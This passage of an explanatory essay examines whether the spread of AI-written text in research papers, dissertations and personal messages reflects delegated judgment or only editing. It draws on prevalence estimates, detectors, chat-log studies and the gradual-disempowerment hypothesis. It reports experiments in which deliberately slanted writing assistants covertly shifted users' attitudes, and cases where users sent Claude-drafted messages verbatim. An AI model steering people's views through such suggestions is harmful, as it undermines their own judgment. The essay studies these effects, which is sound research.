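# Whether the spread of AI-written text shows delegated judgment or only editing

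## What a share of AI-written text measures

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text in reply to written instructions. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have used them to correct, translate, rewrite and draft much of what they publish under their own names, including research papers, peer reviews, letters and speeches. Models use some words far more often than people do, which lets researchers estimate prevalence, the share of a body of text whose wording shows signs of a model, whether the model edited the text or wrote it. In biomedicine and astronomy, the estimates now exceed half of recent papers. The meaning of these figures is disputed because the same wording can appear whether an author had a model tidy up a finished argument or let it supply the argument.

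*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is a paper on how people could lose control of their own institutions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues disclose at the end that they used Claude and ChatGPT "to help with various parts of writing and editing this text". They do not specify which parts, or whether the models smoothed sentences or proposed them. If enough of that help survived into the final wording, the paper counts towards the prevalence of AI-written text. The ideas are probably the authors' own, since they cite earlier human writers who made similar arguments, but a word count would not reveal that history.

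Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, disclose that Claude first drafted parts of their discussion of findings and of their data appendix, and that they substantially revised all of it by hand. Most authors disclose nothing. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found explicit disclosures in only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on the matter. Researchers therefore have to infer from the text how common the practice is.

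The question matters beyond publishing ethics because it bears on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that gave Kulveit and colleagues' paper its name. It holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their part in running them, with no sudden takeover and no AI that sets out to seize power. On this view, these institutions now serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. The feared end state is that people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. To detect the process early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that humans rather than AI primarily create. Figures on the prevalence of AI-written text seem to supply that metric already, but they are hard to use as a warning sign until someone can tell AI that augments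 people from AI that displaces their influence, which the paper lists as an open research question.

If the rise in AI-written text reflects delegated judgment, authors are letting the model settle what a text claims, argues or decides, and a different model, or none, would have led to a different position. A jump from 20% to 60% would then mean that much of what journals print no longer originates with the people who sign it, and that the companies that train the models have gained some say over its content. If the rise reflects only editing, people still work out what they think and use the model as they once would have used a copy editor or translator. The share of AI-written text could then reach 100% without anyone losing influence, and scientists who write in a second language would gain some. Both explanations can be true of different papers in the same journal, so the dispute is about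 how many papers fit each.

### The mixture estimate

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, estimated prevalence in a collection of 1.1 million papers without trying to catch any individual one. They treat the collection as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P is the distribution of words in human text, Q is the distribution in model text, and α is the share of the mixture that comes from Q. Liang and colleagues estimated P from papers from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and Q from text they had a model write. In each set, they recorded the fraction of sentences containing each word. Then they took a month of new papers and found the α that made the observed sentences most probable. To check the method, they mixed model sentences into papers from 2022 in known proportions between 0% and 25%. The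 estimates came within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

One word is enough to show the arithmetic, with invented numbers. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 2% of human sentences and 12% of model sentences, and that a month's papers contain 10,000 sentences, 400 of which include the word. At share α, the mixture would contain it at a rate of 0.02(1 − α) + 0.12α. With a single word, the best fit is the α at which this rate equals the observed 0.04:

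0.02 + 0.10α = 0.04, so α = 0.20

The estimate is that 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences have a model's wording, but it doesn't show which ones. Of the 400 sentences containing "pivotal", 160 should be human (2% of 8,000), so accusing an author based on that word alone would be wrong 40% of the time. The real calculation uses the full vocabulary, which makes the overall estimate much steadier.

What α means depends on how the researchers made Q. Liang and colleagues had a model reduce a human-written paragraph to an outline, then write a full paragraph from that outline. They used this method because a model asked to write a paper from only a title would have invented results. They wanted to see how the paragraph would read if a model had generated it with almost the same content. This is a sensible way to isolate style, and it means that the content of every sentence in Q originally comes from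 a human author and only the wording is the model's.

The 2,000 sentences may come from authors who typed a topic into ChatGPT and pasted in the output, or from authors who wrote complete drafts in Korean and had the model translate them into English. If the model's English contains "pivotal" 12% of the time in both cases, the count is 400 and α is 0.20 either way, so the fit can't distinguish between them.

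Partial rewriting makes the estimate still harder to interpret. Suppose a moderate edit raises the rate of "pivotal" from 2% to 7%. Then 4,000 moderately edited sentences and 6,000 untouched ones also yield 400 occurrences (280 plus 120), and the formula again returns 0.20, although a model has now worked on twice as many sentences. A larger vocabulary helps somewhat, but the analyst still has to express everything between human and model text as a blend of the two. The estimate also depends on the choice of Q. Two teams fitted mixtures to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and arrived at 35% and 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the gap to the different prompts and models behind each team's sample of model text.

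The method screens out the lightest editing. When Liang and colleagues had a model only proofread 1,000 abstracts in each of several fields, the estimated α rose by only about one percentage point. The mildest version of the editing reading, in which authors ask only for corrected commas and verb endings, therefore can't explain most of the measured rise, which must come from heavier rewording. But an author who has decided every claim in advance could still use a model for heavier rewording, and a full translation would register in much the same way as generated prose.

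A reviewer can also delegate judgment without adding to α, by asking a model whether to reject a paper and then writing up the verdict in their own words. The share of AI-written text is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much judgment is delegated.

### Excess words and trained detectors

Another group of estimates does not use Q. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for style words whose frequency jumped after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

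Holzwarth and colleagues tightened the calculation. In their simplest example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts by December 2025, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Even if models put "these" in every abstract they wrote or edited, the additional uses could come only from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. To produce an excess of 17 points, models must have written or edited at least 0.17/0.67 of all abstracts, or about 25%. They then repeated this calculation with sets of marker words and took the highest bound as their estimate.

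All of this depends on the predicted 33%, which nobody can check. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) quotes an astronomy preprint's statement that the frequency words would have had without language models "stopped being observable in November 2022". Even a correct prediction would not show what caused the excess. Kousha and Thelwall, who also counted such words in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, state that their results cannot separate generated text from edited text, or either of them from the work of human writers who have picked up the style. Andrew Gray of University College London described a practical consequence in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work of Holzwarth and colleagues. Journals struggle to filter out low-quality generated papers, he pointed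 out, because papers that a model has processed look alike, however much or little it contributed.

Trained detectors are neural networks that score how likely it is that a model wrote a particular passage. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She, posted January 2026) ran one called Pangram over full papers in overlapping windows of several hundred words. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. To confirm that Pangram would catch model text, the study deleted a section from each of ten older papers and had several models write a replacement, given the rest of the paper. Pangram classified nearly all the replacements as fully AI-generated. The substance of those sections came from research that humans had done and written up, so here too a positive result concerns the wording.

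### Recent levels and what they count

Two other estimates are more recent. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Siler scored 7.3 million articles from four large publishers on how often they used 228 marker words. Gross and colleagues examined nearly all the science and engineering dissertations that US doctoral students filed from 2019 to 2026.

| Source | Texts | Level | What the figure counts |
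|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts on a preprint server | 22.5%, September 2024 | Sentences with substantial model wording |
| Siler | Journal articles from four publishers | 57%, 2025 | Articles with signs of model influence in their vocabulary |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 77%, 2025; 89%, December 2025 | Papers with signs of model wording in any main section |
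| She | Papers from 13 biomedical journals | 12.4%, 2025 | Papers with at least one passage that Pangram classes as AI-written |
| Gross and colleagues | US science and engineering dissertations | 29%, 2026 | Dissertations that contain AI writing |

The share depends heavily on the unit counted. If every author in a field had a model rewrite one paragraph of a thirty-paragraph paper, about 3% of sentences but 100% of papers would count as AI-written. Longer texts also produce higher shares because they offer more places to use a model. For December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. Siler's 57% includes everything from subtle influence on the language to articles that a model mostly or entirely generated.

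The most surprising difference in the table is between two estimates for biomedical papers from the same year, 77% and 12.4%. Some of the gap comes from the samples, since She's sample included several highly selective journals and left out the methods sections, but most of it probably comes from different thresholds. A few substituted words are enough to add a paper to the excess-word estimate, whereas Pangram counts a paper only if it attributes a whole passage to a model. Both methods rank the countries in the same order, with South Korea at 85% by excess words and 32% by Pangram, China at 82% and 26%, and the United States at 39% and 7.4%. This suggests that the two methods detect the same behaviour but require different amounts of it. The results are also consistent with most papers containing some model wording and far fewer containing long stretches of it. Only 6 of the 5,077 papers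 in She's sample appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

Differences between countries give some support to the view that authors use AI for editing. Holzwarth and colleagues put 2025 usage at 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere, as one would expect if many authors mainly want help with the language. But that cannot be the whole explanation. Gross and colleagues also find more AI writing among students from non-English-speaking countries, but within the same program and graduating year, students whose dissertations contain it are less likely to go into academic research, especially if they are from the United States. Gross and colleagues conclude that AI appears to be displacing some of the work through which scientists develop expertise. It is equally plausible that students already bound for industry saw less reason to labour over the prose, in which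 case they used AI for the writing but still did the research themselves.

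## What a writer can hand over: words, content, positions, decisions

If a doctoral student does all her own research and then has a model write it up, "editing" is too weak a word for what she has handed over and "delegated judgment" is too strong. Many other uses also fall between the two, and the range is wide even in emails. *Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026) reports interviews with twelve students at North American universities about how they use AI in academic messages. Some had it check their spelling. Others had it adjust the tone, assemble a message from points they supplied, or work out what to say and write the whole message. At some point in this range, the roles reversed and the student checked the system's text.

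It helps to think of editing and delegation as steps on a scale rather than as the only two options. For example, a town councillor might have to answer a resident's letter about a plan to close the library, and later vote on the plan.

| Step | What she asks the model | What stays with her |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting wording | "Fix the grammar in my letter" | Every claim, and nearly all the wording |
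| Translating | "Put my Polish draft into English" | Every claim and the order of the argument |
| Expanding notes | "Turn these four points into a letter" | The main points and the position |
| Supplying content | "Find arguments against the closure and write the letter" | The position |
| Choosing the position | "Should my letter support the closure?" | Her vote, if she makes up her mind about it separately |
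| Making the decision | "How should I vote?" (and she follows the answer) | The formal power to vote otherwise, and the blame |

She doesn't have to hand over words, content, positions and decisions in that order. She could ask the model how to vote and then write every word of the letter herself.

Translation replaces every word of a text but takes over little of the writer's judgment. Pym (2011), in *The translator as non-author, and I am sorry about that*, points out that a translator's "I" refers to someone else, and that we don't usually expect translators to vouch for the claims they translate. A model that translates the councillor's letter takes over a job that never carried responsibility for the content. But she may lose the ability to check the result. If her English is weak, she can't tell whether the translation has turned a tentative remark into a promise.

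Expanding notes is the hardest step to classify, because the writer may have decided almost everything in the notes or almost nothing. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) contrasts an instruction to rewrite a finished news article heavily while preserving all the facts with one to expand a brief introduction into a complete article and add background. The paper classes the result of the second as fully AI-generated because the model selects and organizes the content. Expanding four points with reasons attached is close to the rewriting task. Ren and Cho's example of a prompt, "ask my professor for an extension", leaves the model to decide how to frame the request and what justification to offer. The students in their study mostly kept the model's choices. Some sent the text unchanged and others replaced a few sentences, but none reworked a message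 as a whole. This finding comes from a preliminary analysis of six of the interviews, so it is better evidence that students do this than of how often they do it.

Some people hand over even their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in real conversations with language models, describes a cluster of users who kept asking "what should I do" and "give me the message", on matters from workplace disputes to medication. They used the replies word for word and came back for the next instruction.

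Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, objects to putting all this on a single scale. A person may have checked every line of a text that a model generated, or kept firm control throughout a long conversation with it. Xexéo therefore proposes describing each passage under separate headings, including how it was produced, who evaluated it and who controlled the process. This would be hard to do in a study of a million papers, but the objection is right, and two simpler distinctions address most of it.

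### Content, wording and the person who answers for them

In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) ask separately where a text's content and its expression came from, which gives a grid with four cells.

| | Human wording | AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Human content** | A person writes without a model | A model polishes, restructures or translates a person's draft |
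| **AI content** | A person puts a model's argument into their own words | A model writes the text from a title or a short prompt |

As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *D2C-Routing*, a single score for how AI-like a text is can give the same middling result to a human argument polished by AI and an AI argument reworded by a person. The person did the thinking in the first case but only the phrasing in the second. Both teams built detectors around the grid, but the grid is useful without a detector.

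The boundary between content and expression depends on how researchers define the two. To produce examples of human content in AI wording, Bao and colleagues had models polish or restructure human essays, paper introductions, stories and news articles. They therefore counted restructuring as expression, even though moving an argument's weakest point to the front can change what a reader takes from it. For AI content in human wording, they made generated text read more like a person's, sometimes by hand and sometimes by having a model vary the phrasing or imitate a human sample. Some of the "human" wording was therefore written by a model and only resembles a person's. They acknowledge that the categories are hard to apply when a person and a model take turns on a draft, and that a poem loses much of its meaning when its content is separated from its wording.

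A more basic limit is that the grid leaves out the writer's position. If the councillor has opposed the closure for years and asks a model for arguments, the content and wording of her letter come from the AI, but she already held the position.

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to it. In an example from Goodwin and Goodwin's *Participation* (2004), a press secretary who reads out a statement is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal. A person can therefore give up authorship of every word and remain the principal. Goffman's author chooses both content and wording,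 so the grid divides that role in two. Having a model polish a draft gives away part of the author's role, and having it write the whole text gives away nearly all of it, but neither removes the principal.

However, Goffman describes the principal both as someone whose beliefs the words express and as someone committed to what they say. A speaker with a good speechwriter usually fits both descriptions. Someone who signs a generated opinion piece without reading it is committed to its claims but may never have believed any of them. Publishers' rules ensure only the commitment. According to Xexéo, publishers and scientific societies have converged on the principles that AI can't be an author and that human authors remain responsible for the final text. Under those rules, a human is responsible for every paper, however much of their judgment its authors delegated.

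### Two tests of delegated judgment

Two tests help to tell whether a writer has delegated judgment. The counterfactual test is whether the position would have been different with another model, or with none. The control test is whether the writer reviewed the text and could have rejected it, which takes enough knowledge and time to find a fault and the authority to act on it. A councillor has delegated her judgment by both tests if she pastes in a model's recommendation unread and another model would have produced the opposite one.

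Now suppose she supports the closure and asks a model for the best case against it. The model's answer includes a fact she hadn't considered, that the library is the only place in town where people without a computer can apply for benefits. She checks the fact, weighs it against the savings and changes her mind. Without the model she would have voted the other way, so by the counterfactual test she delegated her judgment. But a letter from a constituent could have had the same effect, and nobody would call that delegation. She freely endorsed the argument, for a reason she can state and defend.

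In most such cases, the test is whether the writer would also have accepted a bad conclusion if the model had argued for it just as fluently. If so, her review made no difference. If she would have seen the flaw, the model informed her judgment but didn't replace it. Even then, she judged only the arguments she saw, and the model had some influence over which ones those were.

The counterfactual test can also miss delegation. An official may approve every application a model recommends in cases so clear that any other model, or the official alone, would have reached the same result. The official has stopped judging, but because no position changes, this becomes visible only when a hard case arrives. Swapping one model for another is an especially weak check if the models share the same leanings, so comparing with no model at all is more informative.

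Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison as an experiment in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, and the result is a hard case for the control test. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. As the others typed, a model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. In a survey afterwards, the people with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the unaided writers.

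Every writer in that group could reject every suggestion. About 30% did, and their attitudes shifted too. Many of them probably disagreed with the suggestions, which should have made a shift towards the suggested view harder to find. A third group read the same arguments as a static list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less. In a second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers measured participants' views weeks beforehand so they could track how each person's views changed. Warning people in advance that the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift.

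An earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had a similar result. After writing with a model that favoured social media, 45% of participants said social media was good for society, while those who wrote without an opinionated model were evenly split. In both studies researchers built in the slant deliberately, and the 2026 study measured only short-term effects. Still, the writers' positions shifted even though they did not knowingly hand anything over and could reject any phrase, so neither "delegation" nor "editing" is the right word for what happened.

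A writer can also fail the control test without delegating any judgment. The councillor who can't read the English version of her Polish letter can't review it properly, but if the translation is faithful, the position is entirely hers. Delegation is therefore clearest when both tests indicate it, and when they disagree, it matters which one failed and why.

### Sorting one paper's use of AI

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) present a detector for mathematical writing in *SnapJudge* and disclose in unusual detail how they used AI. Their disclosure is good practice for applying the grid.

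| Part of the work | Source of the content | Source of the wording | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the main text | The authors' first draft | The authors, then Claude models, then the authors again | Human content, partly AI wording |
| Some other passages | The authors, writing in Chinese | Claude's English translation, with the authors' revisions | Human content, AI wording |
| Prompts for the experiments | Key points from the authors | Claude | Human content, AI wording, if the key points were full enough |
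| Appendix | Unclear | Mainly Claude's first draft, with the authors' revisions | AI wording, between human and AI content |
| Some of the research ideas | Discussions with AI | Whoever wrote the passage | Mixed content, any wording |

"AI drafted the appendix" could mean that the models supplied only the words or also some of the content, and the paper doesn't specify what they worked from. If Claude had the results and notes and only had to write them out, the content is largely human. If it also chose what to explain and which caveats to add, some of the content is the model's.

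By their own account, the authors pass the control test because they reviewed and revised the drafts. They also take full responsibility for the paper, which makes them its principals. The counterfactual test is easy to apply to the polished main text, whose claims would presumably have been the same with another model or none. It is much harder to apply to the ideas that they say "emerged from discussions with AI". The authors proposed the research questions, but they might struggle to work out what they would have studied without those discussions. Of the AI uses they disclose, the discussions bear most directly on delegated judgment, though they may not have affected the wording at all. Polishing could raise the AI-written share of nearly every page, even though it is the use least relevant to delegated judgment.

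### How much an observation can tell

Few papers come with a statement like that, so the evidence is usually indirect: a turn of phrase, a detector's score, an author's answer to a question. An observation separates delegation from editing only as far as this ratio, known as the likelihood ratio, departs from 1:

P(observation | delegation) / P(observation | editing)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the author delegated judgment, divided by its probability if the author only had the text edited. Multiplying the prior odds of delegation by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

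Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in four papers with signs of a model's wording reflects delegated judgment, so the odds of delegation are 1 to 3. If an AI-like style appears in 95% of the delegated papers and 90% of the heavily edited ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and finding the style in a paper raises the probability of delegation from 25% to 26%. Now suppose that someone asks the author to explain a central step of the argument, and the author can't. If that happens with 60% of the delegated papers and 5% of the edited ones, the likelihood ratio is 12, the odds become 4 to 1, and the probability rises from 25% to 80%. A good explanation would lower it to about 12%.

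The same style can be excellent evidence for distinguishing delegation from unaided writing. If it appears in 95% of delegated papers but only 1% of papers that no model has touched, it favours delegation by 95 to 1.

An author's inability to explain a paper is weaker evidence of delegation when innocent causes are common. Authors get nervous, forget work they did two years ago, or face questions about a co-author's section. If 30% of authors who used AI only for editing would also fail to explain their papers, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 2 and the probability of delegation reaches only 40%. One also cannot multiply the ratios for an AI-like vocabulary and a high detector score as if they were independent, because the detector may be reacting to the same vocabulary.

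Across a whole field, researchers can estimate the delegated share more precisely when the two probabilities are further apart. With the original numbers, if 16% of authors fail to explain their argument, the delegated share d follows from 0.60d + 0.05(1 − d) = 0.16, which gives 20%. An error of one percentage point in the observed 16% would move that estimate by about 2 points. With AI-like style, where the rates are 95% and 90%, a one-point error in the observed rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

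## What people ask language models to do with their writing

The prior odds in those examples were invented, but records of what people type into chatbots give a rough idea of the real ones. If most writing requests start from text the user already has, a paper with signs of a model's wording is probably an edited paper, absent other evidence.

The best-known study of such records, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), points that way. It analysed consumer use of ChatGPT up to July 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. GPT-5 sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked its labels against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

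Writing accounted for 28.1% of all ChatGPT messages and, in June 2025, about 40% of messages sent for work. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied, and in the rest they asked for something new. Harvard's D3, a research institute, took this as a sign that professionals typically use ChatGPT more as an editor than as a ghostwriter.

| Type of writing request | Share of all messages | Share of writing messages |
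|---|---|---|
| Edit or critique provided text | 10.6% | 38% |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | 28% |
| Translation | 4.5% | 16% |
| Argument or summary generation | 3.6% | 13% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 5% |

The two-thirds figure includes argument or summary generation as well as editing and translation, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Summarizing a pasted report starts from supplied text, but producing an argument may not, and a councillor who asks for one is asking the model for content. Without argument or summary generation, the share falls to 54%. The "provided text" may also not be the user's own, since people paste in a colleague's email or translate a foreign article they only want to read.

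Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied the same topic labels to 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat. Editing and translation made up 52% of the writing conversations, close to the 54% in OpenAI's data. The agreement is partly luck, because the mix of requests differed. Translation was twice as common as in OpenAI's sample, and fiction was six times as common. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers collect their conversations, so they may not resemble ordinary customers. Still, in both collections roughly half of the writing requests are for editing or translation, and a large minority are for new text.

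OpenAI's more recent *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but it tracks high-level topics, so a request to fix commas and a request for a whole speech both count as writing. It also records whether users are asking for information, having ChatGPT do something, or expressing themselves. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as elsewhere. This "doing" category doesn't separate editing from delegated judgment either, because it includes both translating a finished letter and writing one from scratch.

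### Requests at work

Data from consumer ChatGPT accounts is a poor guide to professional writing. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that this data understates use in workplaces and education because it excludes the products sold to those institutions.

In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that accompanies the company's office software, during one week in February 2026. In almost a quarter of the prompts, people asked the assistant to edit text. Requests to refine content outnumbered requests to generate it in every occupational group, including the groups whose writing matters most to the dispute.

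| Occupational group | Prompts that refine content | Prompts that generate content |
|---|---|---|
| Science and research | 26% | 9% |
| Government and public administration | 34% | 13% |
| Legal and compliance | 32% | 10% |
| Content creation and journalism | 31% | 11% |

Refinement also grew from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% between June and September 2025, while generation stayed level. This supports the editing interpretation more strongly than the consumer data does, because the prompts come from people at work and the growth was in editing. But the sample excludes educational institutions, and so most university researchers. It also excludes commands given inside a document or an email, where someone might well ask for a first draft.

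Anthropic (2026) provides more indirect evidence in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each conversation, a classifier estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's response. In most categories, the response required about one more year of education than the prompt. For academic papers there was no gap, and for blog posts the response was slightly simpler than the prompt. Anthropic suggests that people asking for this kind of writing typically supply draft language or source material in the same register as the result.

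If most users typed "write an essay on inflation" and used the response as it was, the response would probably be at a much higher level than the prompt. The result is therefore evidence that people don't usually produce papers with Claude from one-line requests. It doesn't show that they supplied their own drafts, because including an assignment sheet or someone else's article would also raise the level of the prompt.

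The Index also divides conversations into automation, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and augmentation, where the two collaborate. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly by February. Anthropic's examples of automation are an instruction to translate a document and a request to edit an email and then make it more casual. Chatterji and colleagues would count both as modifying the user's text. A reader who equates automation with delegated judgment could therefore count the same email as delegation under Anthropic's categories and as editing under theirs.

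The number of exchanges is more informative. In Claude's chat window and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can work for hours without supervision, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar. A single prompt can contain a complete draft, and a user can review the result afterwards, so these sessions don't necessarily fail the control test. But the user made no corrections along the way. If more writing moves from chat windows to tools like Claude Code, the ChatGPT figures from 2025 will become a worse guide to how people write.

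### From messages to published text

Even a perfect classification of messages would not give the share of published text that a model generated. Suppose the councillor asks for a letter opposing the library closure, then asks the model in separate messages to shorten it, make the ending warmer and fix the second paragraph. Three of her four messages request edits, although the model supplied all the content and wording. A classifier might recognize that the model wrote the letter, but a request to shorten it looks much the same whoever wrote it. The Microsoft figures have a similar weakness because Counts and colleagues classified one randomly chosen prompt per conversation. The councillor's conversation would have a 75% chance of counting as refinement.

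Counting messages can also understate editing. In the Australian data, conversations about translation averaged 1.35 turns, and those about personal writing or communication averaged 2.57. If ChatGPT's users behaved the same way, translation requests, at 4.5% of messages, would come from slightly more conversations than personal writing requests, at 8.0%.

Length matters as well. Suppose that two-thirds of writing messages are edits, that each edit leads to 150 words of published text, and that each request for a draft leads to 450. These lengths are invented. Three average messages then produce:

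2 × 150 = 300 edited words and 1 × 450 = 450 generated words

Of the 750 published words that a model wrote or edited, 60% are generated, although only a third of the messages asked for a draft. At that ratio of requests, most of the text is generated whenever a draft yields more than twice as many published words as an edit. But if people have whole reports edited, 600 words at a time, and mostly request drafts of 150-word emails, the generated share is 150 words out of 1,350, or 11%. Nobody can tell from message counts alone which case is closer to the truth, because the logs don't record which text users published or whether five edits all concerned the same paragraph.

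A model asked to edit a text may also change what it says. For example, if a user asks for a more persuasive paragraph, the model may add a reason or drop a caveat. The label "editing" describes only the request, so finding out whether the meaning changed requires comparing the revision with the original.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens between the request and the finished text. The experiment saved participants' chats and took a snapshot of their text every five seconds of activity. AI-generated drafts were central to the writing process, though participants did not necessarily adopt them word for word. People who start with a blank page and a task to finish may use a model quite differently from people who start with a draft, and chat logs mix the two groups.

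The largest omission is what people ask before they start writing. About half of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study were requests for information or advice, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that its economic value comes through decision support. If the councillor asks whether to support the closure, her question probably counts as practical guidance, while her later request to fix the grammar of her letter counts as writing. An analyst who looked only at the writing messages would see the edit but miss the earlier question, where she may have let the model decide her position.

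### Personal messages and delegated decisions

*Who's in Charge?* looks for delegation across whole conversations on any topic. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one of the paper's examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, their action no longer expresses their values, even though they understood the issue and knew what they thought. By this definition, a comment written entirely by AI does no harm if it states the person's position correctly.

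The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, in which the AI could distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe delegation of moral judgments and severe delegation of value-laden actions each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development.

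When users delegated value-laden actions, they most often had Claude write the complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the texts verbatim or nearly so. The researchers mostly inferred this from replies such as "I'll send this", but some users later confirmed it. In about 50 instances, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Such cases are probably undercounted, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

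These are clear examples of people letting a model decide what to say, in texts where they might be expected to care most about speaking for themselves. The practice may also be growing. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain the increase. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so people who delegate like this often like the result at the time.

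The low rate of severe cases gives only limited support to the editing reading. The study rated delegated action as severe only when a user outsourced many decisions across different parts of life, and it counted help with technical tasks as no delegation at all. A biologist who had Claude write the discussion section of a paper, and accepted whatever it concluded, might well receive the lowest rating. The study shows that extreme dependence is uncommon among Claude's users, but ordinary delegation in professional writing could still be common.

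### What authors say about their own use

Authors know more than any classifier about how they wrote a paper, but they disagree about where editing ends and delegation begins. Most professors interviewed for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) regarded AI as benign when it refined language or gave feedback, particularly for non-native English speakers. One of them, Amanda, asked how using a language model differed from pasting Google Translate's output into a dissertation. Another objection was that AI would replace thinking: "I don't want ChatGPT to come in and think for me."

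David, another of the professors, thought it acceptable to have ChatGPT write a third of an introduction and to use that as inspiration or a first draft to iterate on. The first version of what to say would then have come from the model, which is more than polishing, even if the finished text kept little of the model's wording and David considered every sentence. An author who worked this way and one who only had the grammar corrected could both sincerely describe the process as help with writing.

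Formal disclosures of AI use are too rare to settle the matter. The Peking University researchers found them in about 0.1% of papers published since 2023, whereas the Pangram detector flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers in She's sample. The ratio of more than 100 to 1 is rough because the samples cover different journals and years, but no plausible difference between them would explain the whole gap.

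The gap shows that authors conceal or neglect to mention their use of AI, but it is almost no help in working out how they used it. Authors who share Amanda's view may see no more reason to declare a language model than a spell checker, while those who let a model choose their argument have an obvious reason to keep quiet. If 99.9% of each group says nothing, silence is no evidence of which group an author belongs to. The few who disclose are unlikely to be typical, since it is easier to admit that a model corrected your grammar than that it supplied your conclusion. Even if every disclosure mentioned only language editing, it would be unsafe to assume that the authors who disclosed nothing also used AI only for editing.

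## How detectors grade the degree of AI involvement

Few authors disclose how they used a model, so the remaining evidence has to come from the text itself. Early detectors only classified text as model-written or not, which does little to distinguish a polished paper from a generated one. Newer detectors are meant to grade how much the model did.

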